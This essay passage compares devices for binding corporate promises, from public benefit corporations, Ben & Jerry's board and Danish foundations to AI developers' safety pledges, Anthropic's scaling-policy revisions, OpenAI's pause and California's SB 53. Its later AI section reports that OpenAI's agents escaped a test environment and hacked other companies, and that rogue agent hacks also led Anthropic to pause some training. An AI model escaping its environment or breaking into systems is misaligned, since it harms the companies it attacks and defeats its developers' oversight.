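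In July 2026 a Delaware court ruled for the first time on how a PBC's directors must behave when control of the company changes hands. The company, MPower, lends to international students and had run short of cash in January 2025. Two of its lenders offered new loans if they could also convert nearly $109m of existing debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with a valuation of $15.50 a share in 2021. Their combined stake would rise from about 25% to 85%. Stockholders with more than half the shares objected and asked for a vote, but a committee of independent directors approved the deal without one.

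Some of the stockholders sued, and Judge Cook dismissed the case in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026). The directors of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best price when they sell control. Cook held that a PBC's directors have no such duty because it would conflict with the requirement to balance three interests. The stockholders had complained only that the directors should have looked harder for a better deal, which concerned just one of those interests. The law firm Sidley, in *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026), points out that the directors' legal protection also defeated the claim against the lenders.

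The ruling helps a board that wants to reject a high bid from a buyer who would drop the company's pledges, but it doesn't help anyone force a reluctant board to reject one. Once the lenders held 85% of MPower, they would have enough votes to end its public benefit corporation status by themselves.

That vote has become easier to win. When Delaware created the PBC in 2013, an existing company needed approval from 90% of each class of shares to become one, and from 2015 it needed two-thirds, according to the law firm WSGR. Since 2020, a simple majority of the outstanding shares has been enough to adopt the status or drop it, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Amendments to Delaware's General Corporation Law* (2020). The change probably encouraged more companies to become PBCs. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen that are publicly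 traded or plan to be. The change also weakened the commitment, but a company can restore some of its strength by writing a higher threshold into its charter.

A company can also drop PBC status without telling the public, as many companies did with their emissions targets. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which began as a Nevada PBC, gave up the status in May 2024. According to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, the change became public the following year, when CNBC reported it based on state records.

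### Etsy's certificate

People often confuse PBCs with B Corps, which are companies certified by B Lab, a non-profit that assesses social and environmental performance. The certification is a private label with no legal force, and a company can be either one without the other. The shoe company Allbirds was both. It explained in a B Lab handbook (2021) that its charter named environmental conservation as its public benefit, and that it had chosen to seek certification, which it had to renew every three years.

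Neither kept Allbirds in its original business. After its shoe business struggled, the company moved into AI infrastructure, and by June 2026 it had a new name, a new chief executive and $100m of financing, but no customers or data centres (Constantin (2026), in *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot*).

B Lab does ask certified companies to adopt a legal form like the PBC where one is available. Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, was certified in 2012 and listed its shares in 2015. To stay certified, it had to become a PBC. By early 2017 its shares were trading well below their offer price, and investors, including the hedge fund black-and-white Capital, were pressing it to cut costs. In May the board replaced the chief executive, and within two months Etsy had announced it would cut more than a fifth of its staff. At the end of the year it let the certificate lapse.

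Etsy called conversion complicated and untested for a listed company. That was partly fair, since conversion would have needed the votes of two-thirds of Etsy's shares, and WSGR knew of no listed Delaware company that had converted by mid-2020. But investors who wanted lower costs also had little reason to vote for it. B Lab could only withdraw its certification, and Etsy's share price more than doubled over the following year. The new management's cuts and faster sales growth probably explain the rise, but there is no sign that losing the certification did Etsy much harm.

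### Ben & Jerry's and its two owners

Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's for $326m in 2000. The founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, did not want to sell, but Unilever had offered nearly 25% more than the market price and shareholders pressed them to accept (*$326 million persuades Ben & Jerry's to sell out*, The Seattle Times, 2000). In return, the founders obtained unusual protection. Ben & Jerry's kept its own board, with primary responsibility for its social mission and brand integrity, while Unilever controlled finance and operations, according to the merger agreement attached to *Ben and Jerrys v. Conopco Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits* (Cohen, 2022). Food Online (2000) reported that two directors could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it broke the agreement.

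The arrangement was first seriously tested in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's chose to end its sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Several American states' pension funds sold their Unilever shares in protest. In 2022 Unilever got around the board's decision by selling the Israeli business to its local licensee, which kept the ice cream on sale in the West Bank. The board sued, failed to obtain an injunction and settled.

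Ben & Jerry's and its directors sued Unilever again in 2024, accusing it of blocking statements about Gaza. They later accused it of suppressing planned criticism of President Trump and removing a chief executive who supported Ben & Jerry's activism. Unilever denied censorship and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

The dispute then moved to who could sit on the board. Under the merger agreement, the parent cannot remove an independent director unless most of the independent directors request it in writing, according to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026). But new rules limited directors to nine years, counting years already served, which forced out three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that by late January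 2026 six of the eight board members had gone, and the two who remained had links to the parent company and Unilever.

The independent directors call this a purge, while Unilever says it lawfully applied the governance rules (BakeryandSnacks, *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026)). In December 2025, Unilever spun off Magnum, the ice cream company that now owns Ben & Jerry's. Unilever kept 19.9% of Magnum (Reuters, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* (2026)). Magnum has accused Mittal of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026)), and Mittal is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation.

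In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. Stempel (2026), in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*, reports that the judge found the agreement's "plain meaning" gave neither the independent directors nor the company's charitable foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf. The plaintiffs had argued in their *Opposition to TMICC Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that this reading would defeat the board's express duty to protect the brand and the mission. If Food Online's account was right, the agreement may have given the right to sue to two particular board seats rather than to the whole board. The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules, and claims over $4.5m of missed payments continue.

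Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new members of the independent board and signalled that it would replace the foundation. *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) quotes Cohen's view that the changes threaten the company's "heart and soul", while a spokesperson said the changes were about good governance under the merger agreement. The foundation says it will close by the end of 2026 because Magnum cut its funding, an account Magnum disputes.

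Ben & Jerry's still does some political work. Its chief executive spoke publicly about democracy before the November midterm elections, and the company supports refugees in Britain. *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* (Brady, 2026) reports that sales grew by more than 9% in the third quarter, so customers don't seem to have punished Magnum. But the owner, or managers it appoints, can now decide which causes are safe to support, which the agreement was supposed to prevent. A better contract would have set fixed rules on who may serve as a director, given the independent directors an explicit right to sue, and guaranteed the foundation's income.

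### Editors and their proprietors

Rupert Murdoch accepted similar restrictions when he bought The Times and The Sunday Times in 1981. To win the British government's consent without a competition inquiry, he promised that independent directors would have to approve the appointment or dismissal of an editor, and that editors would control their papers' opinions and instruct journalists. Breaking these conditions was a criminal offence.

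Harold Evans, whom Murdoch had moved from The Sunday Times to edit The Times, lasted a year. When Murdoch asked him to resign in March 1982, Evans replied that only the independent directors could dismiss him. Within days he resigned, worn down by the pressure and by divisions among his staff, so the directors had no dismissal to vote on, and nobody was prosecuted.

The directors used their power in 2013, when Murdoch's company chose John Witherow as editor of The Times. They refused at first to confirm him because they were concerned that the company planned to merge the two papers. Witherow spent about eight months as acting editor before they agreed. The government released the company from the undertakings in 2022, at the company's request.

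The Wall Street Journal's safeguards also failed to cover resignations. When Murdoch's News Corporation bought the paper's parent company for about $5bn in 2007, it agreed that a five-member committee would have to approve the hiring and firing of the paper's top editors. The managing editor, Marcus Brauchli, resigned in April 2008, about four months after the deal closed. The committee complained that it had learned of his departure too late to intervene, but it approved his successor. An owner can get around a rule on firing by making an editor's job miserable or paying the editor to leave. The approval rule should therefore cover resignations too, and the committee should hear from the editor in private before a resignation takes effect.

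When Reuters sold shares to the public in 1984, it issued a single founders' share to a separate company, whose trustees could then outvote all other shareholders to protect the news agency's independence. Reuters' rules also barred any investor from owning 15% or more. In 2008 the trustees waived that limit so that the Thomson family's company could take majority control of the merged Thomson Reuters. Their chairman argued that Reuters' survival mattered more than the principle because Reuters could not uphold any principles if it failed.

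The trustees waived the ownership limit but kept the share, and Thomson Reuters still operates under the remaining principles. This is a better record than that of The Times, partly because the trustees could block a change without asking a court or a minister. But nobody outside could overrule their decision to waive the limit, so the limit depended entirely on them.

### Foundations that own companies

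In Denmark, a founder can give control of a company to a foundation that has no owners. The foundation usually holds shares with extra votes, spends its dividends on research or charity, and often chooses its own new board members. The founder's family can't take the shares back. A government authority supervises the foundation and must consent to important changes to its charter. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the drug company Novo Nordisk but has about 77% of the votes. The Carlsberg Foundation, which a brewer founded in 1876 to support science, similarly controls the Carlsberg brewery.

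The evidence suggests that such companies are not badly run, even though nobody personally profits from running them well. Thomsen and Rose (2004), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed about as well as other listed companies. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, found that Danish foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies. According to a commonly quoted figure from this research, about 60% of these companies survive for 40 years, compared with about 10% of others.

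The gap in survival is too large to credit to the foundations alone. Founders tend to create a foundation to own their company when it is already established and profitable, and perhaps when no heir wants to run it. Researchers can compare companies of similar size and age, but they can't observe everything a founder knew about the company's prospects. Nobody has assigned companies to foundation ownership at random, the way Texas in effect assigned oil producers the dates on which they had to buy bonds.

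A company's long survival is also weak evidence that it kept its promises, because it may never have made any that were expensive to keep. A drafter can learn more from what foundations did when their founding rules conflicted with financial interests. Carlsberg's foundation had to own at least 51% of the brewery's capital. In 2007 it changed its charter to require only 25% of the capital and a majority of the votes. This kept the foundation in control while letting Carlsberg issue new shares to help pay for its part of the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle.

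Novo Nordisk's foundation used its power in 2025 to make the company more competitive. The company's shares had lost more than half their value as its American rival Eli Lilly gained ground in weight-loss drugs. In May the board announced that the chief executive would leave. In October the chair and six other independent directors said they would step down because the foundation wanted faster and more extensive changes to the board than they did. The foundation had enough votes to elect its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former Novo Nordisk chief executive, to chair the company as well.

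The foundation may have been right about the company's problems, but the episode shows how quickly a controlling foundation can replace a board, and that it may do so for commercial reasons. It also left one person chairing both the foundation and the company's board. Hansmann and Thomsen, who studied how foundations govern their companies, found that companies did better when the foundation's board kept some distance from management. A foundation whose chair also runs the company's board is badly placed to notice that the company is breaking a promise.

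### The sale of Hershey

Milton Hershey left his chocolate company to a trust for a boarding school for needy children in Hershey, Pennsylvania. By 2002 the trust held about 77% of the votes and had more than half of its wealth in the company's shares. That July, news broke that the trustees wanted to sell. Selling made financial sense because a charity that depends on one company can lose much of its income if that company declines. But workers and residents feared that a buyer would close the local factories.

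Nobody in the town had a clear right to stop the trustees, but Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, had one because American states supervise charitable trusts. He asked a court to block the sale, and in early September a judge temporarily barred the trustees from completing one. Later that month the trustees rejected an offer of about $12.5bn from the chewing gum maker Wrigley and called off the sale. The state then passed a law that made it harder for such a trust to give up control of a company.

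An outside enforcer therefore stopped a sale that the trustees, acting alone, could have completed. But the enforcer, Fisher, had interests of his own. He was running for governor, and the people who most wanted him to act were voters in the town, while the trust's purpose was to help the children at the school. Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, used the changes in Hershey's share price when the sale was announced and when it was cancelled to estimate that blocking it cost shareholders about $2.7bn, including about $850m for the trust itself.

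That estimate counts only money and leaves out the harm a factory closure would have done to the town. But it suggests that an enforcer may protect something other than the stated mission. A drafter should state in writing whom the trustees serve and what they must do when those people's interests conflict, because otherwise the enforcer will decide.

### Whether ownership binds best

An owner can replace managers who break a promise, whereas a regulator or campaigner can only penalize them. People who favour foundations argue that this makes ownership the strongest commitment, but their argument doesn't explain what stops owners, such as Unilever and the Hershey trustees, from breaking the promise themselves.

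Suppose a foundation owns 30% of Harrow's shares and holds a majority of its votes, and that returning to the solvent would earn Harrow another $30m a year. If Harrow paid all of this out as dividends, the foundation would have $9m more a year for its charitable work. Trustees who fund a children's hospital might honestly conclude that the money would do more good than the pledge. A trustee with a single veto share and no dividends would gain nothing by agreeing to the change, but would know less about the business. Such a trustee could also block only changes to the pledge that Harrow asked for, so the veto would be useless if Harrow went back to the solvent in secret.

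Owners that cannot be removed may also become complacent. A foundation board that chooses its own successors can keep weak members for decades, and outside shareholders with a minority of the votes cannot replace them. Supervision by a public authority partly addresses this, but an authority that checks whether a foundation follows its charter may not judge whether the company kept a particular pledge.

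Ownership is probably best used to back a specific promise that other people can check. The charter of Harrow's foundation could require it to keep the solvent limit, with an independent laboratory testing the paint and a public authority approving any change. This would address the weaknesses in the foundation's position better than a general duty to do good. The same questions about who supervises the foundation apply to OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust.

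The cases compare as follows.

| Device | Who can enforce it | Who can change or end it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware PBC | Stockholders with 2% of the shares, or $2m worth if listed and that is less | A majority of the shares, unless the charter sets a higher threshold | MPower's directors approved a change of control without a stockholder vote, and the suit against them failed |
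| B Corp certificate | B Lab, by withdrawing it | The company, by letting it lapse | Etsy gave it up in 2017 |
| Ben & Jerry's independent board | Reportedly two directors; the others have only limited rights to sue | The parent changed who could serve, which directors may still challenge | Six of eight board members had gone by January 2026 |
| Undertakings at The Times | Independent directors and the government | The government | An editor resigned under pressure in 1982; directors delayed an appointment in 2013; the undertakings ended in 2022 |
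| Reuters founders' share | Trustees | Trustees can waive the ownership limit | Trustees let the Thomson family take control in 2008 but kept the other principles |
| Danish foundation | The foundation's board and a public authority | The board, with the authority's consent | Carlsberg's foundation loosened its ownership rule in 2007; Novo Nordisk's forced a change of board in 2025 |
| Hershey Trust | Pennsylvania's attorney general, through the courts | Trustees, subject to the courts and state law | The attorney general obtained an order against a sale in 2002, and the trustees dropped it |

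## How AI developers' safety pledges have fared under pressure

AI developers' safety pledges are only a few years old, but some have already become hard to keep. Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause training, and Google deleted a promise not to build weapons. But Anthropic kept its limits on military use and lost government business as a result, and OpenAI paused some training after its models broke into other companies' systems. The broadest study of these pledges, which covers the White House commitments, provides more evidence about what companies publish than about how they respond to pressure.

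### Scoring the White House commitments

Seven companies signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023, eight more signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company hires outsiders to attack its models and find weaknesses. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point only where these contained enough evidence.

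The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3% (25 of 30 indicators), and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies scored worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The companies averaged 17% on this commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company that guards its weights closely but publishes nothing about it gets the same zero as one that leaves them exposed, so a low score may not mean that a company did nothing. Companies have good reasons to keep some security details private, and only one of the eight commitments promised public reporting. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they have little to guard. Wang and colleagues reply that companies could disclose more without harming their security or their business. They are probably right, but the scores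 still don't show which of the 11 companies broke their word.

The high scores are hard to interpret too. Most indicators measure whether a company does something at all, such as supporting research on climate change or cancer, and many companies would have done this without a pledge. Pledges that a company later had a strong reason to break are more informative.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

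Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI safety levels loosely based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A level 3 model, for example, might substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Higher levels required stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models advanced faster than it could put these protections in place.

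Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this promise perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. The version in force from May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's safety policy seems to have had some effect. In May 2025 the company activated its level 3 safeguards, which include software that blocks dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop these safeguards and describes the cost as reasonable. Outsiders can't check how much Anthropic would have done without the policy.

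Anthropic also loosened the policy as level 3 approached. In 2023 it had promised to define its tests for level 4 before training level 3 models, but it dropped that promise in March 2025. On 14 May 2025 it excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the level 3 security standard, arguing that such insiders did not significantly affect the risk at that level. It activated the safeguards the same month. Both retreats were small, and Anthropic recorded them in its changelog.

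Anthropic (2026) also admitted small misses in its review of the policy's first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Most firms were less candid about their 2020 emissions targets. But Anthropic responded to the late tests by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six, which made the rule easier to keep.

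### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic promised to maintain its level 3 protections whatever its rivals did. Many of the stronger safeguards for future models became industry recommendations, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that these recommendations now include a security standard meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing model weights, and that Anthropic removed the language implying it would pause.

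The company added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it grades itself on. It says the goals are not "hard commitments", but it keeps old versions of the roadmap online so readers can see what changed. By April 2026 it had reported meeting two goals. One was to launch ambitious research projects on security, which is much easier than completing them.

Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. These reports assess the overall danger from its public models and some it uses only internally, and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy approve them. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. Anthropic could therefore publish a finding that the risk is high and still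 go ahead.

Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. Version 3.0 defined a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their criticisms, but they cannot stop a release. Anthropic also decides whether a model is capable enough to require their review.

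Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if the cost is similar, but it may not delay a model to do so.

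Neither promise to delay applies in a close race with one careless rival, even though commercial pressure would be greatest then. Anthropic also judges for itself how far ahead it is and how safe its rivals are, often with little information about them. An independent body could measure paint makers' sales for Harrow, but nobody has an equivalent measure of AI developers' precautions.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July.

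| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Stated that Anthropic may pause even when no clause requires it; clarified the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the trust request outside reviews and approve the choice of reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Revised the AI research threshold again; required Anthropic to disclose when it redacts a report; guaranteed unredacted reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

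Version 3.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* strengthened the policy, because trustees can now ask for a review that managers may not want. Version 3.4 (2026) reduced the number of employees who are certain to see a full report, although Anthropic gave a plausible security reason. Anthropic also writes in that version that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its promises do not cover, but this is only an aspiration.

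### Whether Anthropic broke its promise

Anthropic gives several reasons for the change. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but slower laboratory trials have not shown that the risk is high. Governments have done less than it hoped. Some of the strongest precautions may be impossible for one company to take alone, and the research organisation RAND reports that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic also argues that if it paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

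Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic's old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive precautions or a pause. Heavier penalties can similarly encourage polluters to hide what they know.

The case against Anthropic is that people relied on a promise that turned out to be optional. Williams and Freund report that some have lost trust in the company because it let its commitment to pause look more binding than it was. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. A footnote in the second version, from October 2024, widened this to cover a rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The promise had therefore depended on rivals' behavior for more than a year before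 version 3.0, though only careful readers would have known.

With this change, Anthropic retreated from its promise openly, publishing an explanation and keeping the old versions on its website. It gave up the promise before it had become hard to keep. As far as outsiders can tell, the company had not broken it, because it said that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

Whether the retreat also broke the promise depends on the policy's amendment rule. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. The company appears to have followed this procedure. But the rule required no advance notice or outside consent, so the promise to pause lasted only as long as the board supported it.

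Williams and Freund conclude that being honest about constraints is better than keeping a commitment the company wouldn't follow. That is a reasonable judgement about 2026, but it does less to justify how Anthropic presented the promise in 2023, when it could have said prominently that the promise depended on rivals. Williams and Freund also worry that other developers will cite the change as a reason to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return.

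### Google's weapons pledge

Google made its pledge under pressure from its own staff. In 2018 thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

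The pledge may have cost Google a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10bn. Google dropped out of the bidding in October 2018, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required government certifications, so it might not have won anyway.

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the principles with a version that left out the list. In a blog post, Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote about global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead AI development. Journalists compared the old and new pages and reported what was missing. Google announced the new principles, so this was a retreat, but it came close to a quiet withdrawal because readers had to find the deletion themselves.

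Google could change the principles without anyone else's consent, and no outsider could enforce them. Employees came closest to enforcing them in 2018, when managers feared losing scarce engineers. By 2025 employees had less influence. In 2024 Google had fired about 50 workers after protests against a contract with the Israeli government. The soy moratorium weakened in a similar way, as the European buyers who had helped bring it about became less important to the traders.

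### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200m. The company's terms barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop the two limits.

On 27 February, three days after version 3.0 took effect, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might compromise military systems. The designation keeps Claude out of defence contractors' work for the Pentagon, so it threatened much more than the original contract. Anthropic's executives told a court in March that the government's actions could reduce its 2026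 revenue by billions of dollars, though they had reason to emphasise the harm because they were asking the court to intervene. Anthropic also gained some customers, and its app topped Apple's US download chart.

Anthropic won only partial relief in court that spring. In March a federal judge in California granted it a preliminary injunction, but in April an appeals court refused to suspend a designation that the Pentagon had made under a different law. The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

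This is the clearest example of an AI safety pledge that held under pressure. Anthropic could have changed its terms at any time, and nobody could have sued it for doing so. The government, its customer, was punishing it for keeping the limits. Those limits mainly protect people who don't buy anything from Anthropic, and companies usually lose little business by breaking that kind of promise.

The limits probably held partly because the Pentagon had made a specific demand in public. Anthropic could not give way unnoticed, and employees who cared about the limits would have known at once. The managers may also have believed in the limits regardless of the consequences. But OpenAI took some of the business. Within hours it announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar protections.

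The company may have kept these limits in the same week that it dropped its promise to pause because keeping them required a smaller sacrifice. Losing military customers would reduce its revenue, while a long pause could end its position among the leading developers. The limit on weapons may not be permanent either. Anthropic's stated objection to fully autonomous weapons was that today's models are not reliable enough, and that objection would no longer apply if the company judged later models reliable.

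### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "Critical" abilities in several areas. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

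OpenAI also allows itself to lower its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change publicly, find that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are stricter than the exception in Anthropic's second version, though OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

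In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 25 July Fortune (2026) reported that outside experts thought OpenAI might already have crossed its own red lines.

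The formal finding came later and concerned a different model, Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI also told the White House it planned to delay the release.

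On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which models practise tasks and earn rewards for success) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that OpenAI's framework had committed the company to pausing once a model reached the Critical threshold, and called the pause its first safety-related pause in development.

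OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident. The company confirmed the Critical rating only on 1 September, four days after restarting the large training run, so that confirmation could not have caused the pause. However, the earlier suspicion about Astra did lead OpenAI to pause further work and tighten its controls, so the framework probably had some influence.

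It is also uncertain whether OpenAI fully kept its promise. The company continued some training of Astra in August under the new controls. The rule requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate standards, and OpenAI decides when it has done that. OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test Astra's abilities, but those tests would not show whether it had paused the work it said it had.

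OpenAI said the pause brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored. But continuing would have been risky too, because its models had just broken into other businesses, and a second break-in could have led to lawsuits, lost customers and government intervention. The pause was also short, at two weeks, and OpenAI resumed the large run before releasing Astra.

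Anthropic's behaviour that summer is another reason not to give the framework too much credit. In mid-August the company said that a pause on its most capable models would not be required if developers followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Yet by 2 September it had revealed that it too had temporarily paused some training over concerns about rogue agents, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Anthropic had withdrawn its general promise to pause six months earlier. If it paused some training without that promise, OpenAI might have done the same without the framework.

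The people who apply OpenAI's framework depend on the company. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains. The company is also rewriting the framework, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This could strengthen the rule. But OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and it is instead revising the rule after learning how much a pause costs.

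## Laws, courts and owners that now stand behind AI pledges

Since 1 January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. OpenAI can still rewrite its own safety rules, but the state can penalise it for breaking the ones it has published. New York and the European Union have passed related laws, and in November 2026 the plaintiffs in two lawsuits asked California courts to act against developers under much older laws. OpenAI has also given some control to a foundation, and Anthropic to a trust, to protect each company's mission.

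### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 places its strictest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500m in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must explain how the company decides that a model may be dangerous, what it then does, and how it protects unreleased model weights. It must also cover models used only inside the company. The law does not set a required level of safety for models.

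SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1bn of property damage. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A company releasing a new frontier model must publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

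A company violates the law if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report a serious incident, makes a materially misleading statement about its risks or compliance, or departs from its own framework. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1m per violation. Lawmakers cut this maximum from $10m before passing the bill, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. They also exempted misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith.

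A $1m penalty is small for companies of this size. If a framework required a developer to delay a release at a cost of $100m, the state would have to count 100 separate violations to cancel out the gain from ignoring it, even if it were certain to prove the breach. The law doesn't explain how to count violations. SB 53 therefore does little to raise the direct cost of breaking a promise that is expensive to keep. It may do more to make breaches easier to prove, because a company must now put its rules in writing and can't lawfully stop publishing them.

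That chance still depends on someone finding the breach. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 protects employees who report a violation if their job is to manage the risk of serious incidents. If one of these employees shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Other staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

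### Rewriting the framework

SB 53 penalises a developer for failing to follow its own framework, but the developer can weaken that framework without anyone's consent. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026 and published its reasons, which appears to be the kind of change the law allows. The 30-day period also seems to let a company loosen a rule, release a model the next day and explain the change several weeks later.

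A company can also word a framework so loosely that it is hard to break. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to comply with both SB 53 and European rules, sorts risks into three tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It calls most of its tiers for loss of control "exploratory", and says that OpenAI "may" consult outside experts. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the framework. Material changes go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "for oversight", a phrase that does not clearly give the committee a veto.

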